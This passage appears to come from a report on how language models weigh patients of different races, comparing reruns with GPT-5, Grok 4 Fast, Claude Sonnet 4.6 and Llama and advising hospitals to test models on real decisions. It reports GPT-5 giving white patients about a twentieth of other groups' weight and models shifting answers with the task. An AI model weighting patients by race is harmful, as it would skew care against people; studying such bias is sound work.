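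Results for GPT-4o are weak evidence about the models people use now. In the rerun with newer models, GPT-5's answers gave most racial groups almost equal weight but gave white patients about a twentieth of the weight of the others, while answers from xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to weighting all groups equally. The rerun used much the same kind of question as Mazeika and colleagues, so the doubts about wording apply to its figures too. In the tests by Trhlik and colleagues, answers depended on the task most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in any of these studies, and least for the small Llama model. More capable models may be better at adapting to what a task seems to require. If so, a hospital will learn little from a model's answers to a general questionnaire and will have to test it on the decisions it will actually make.
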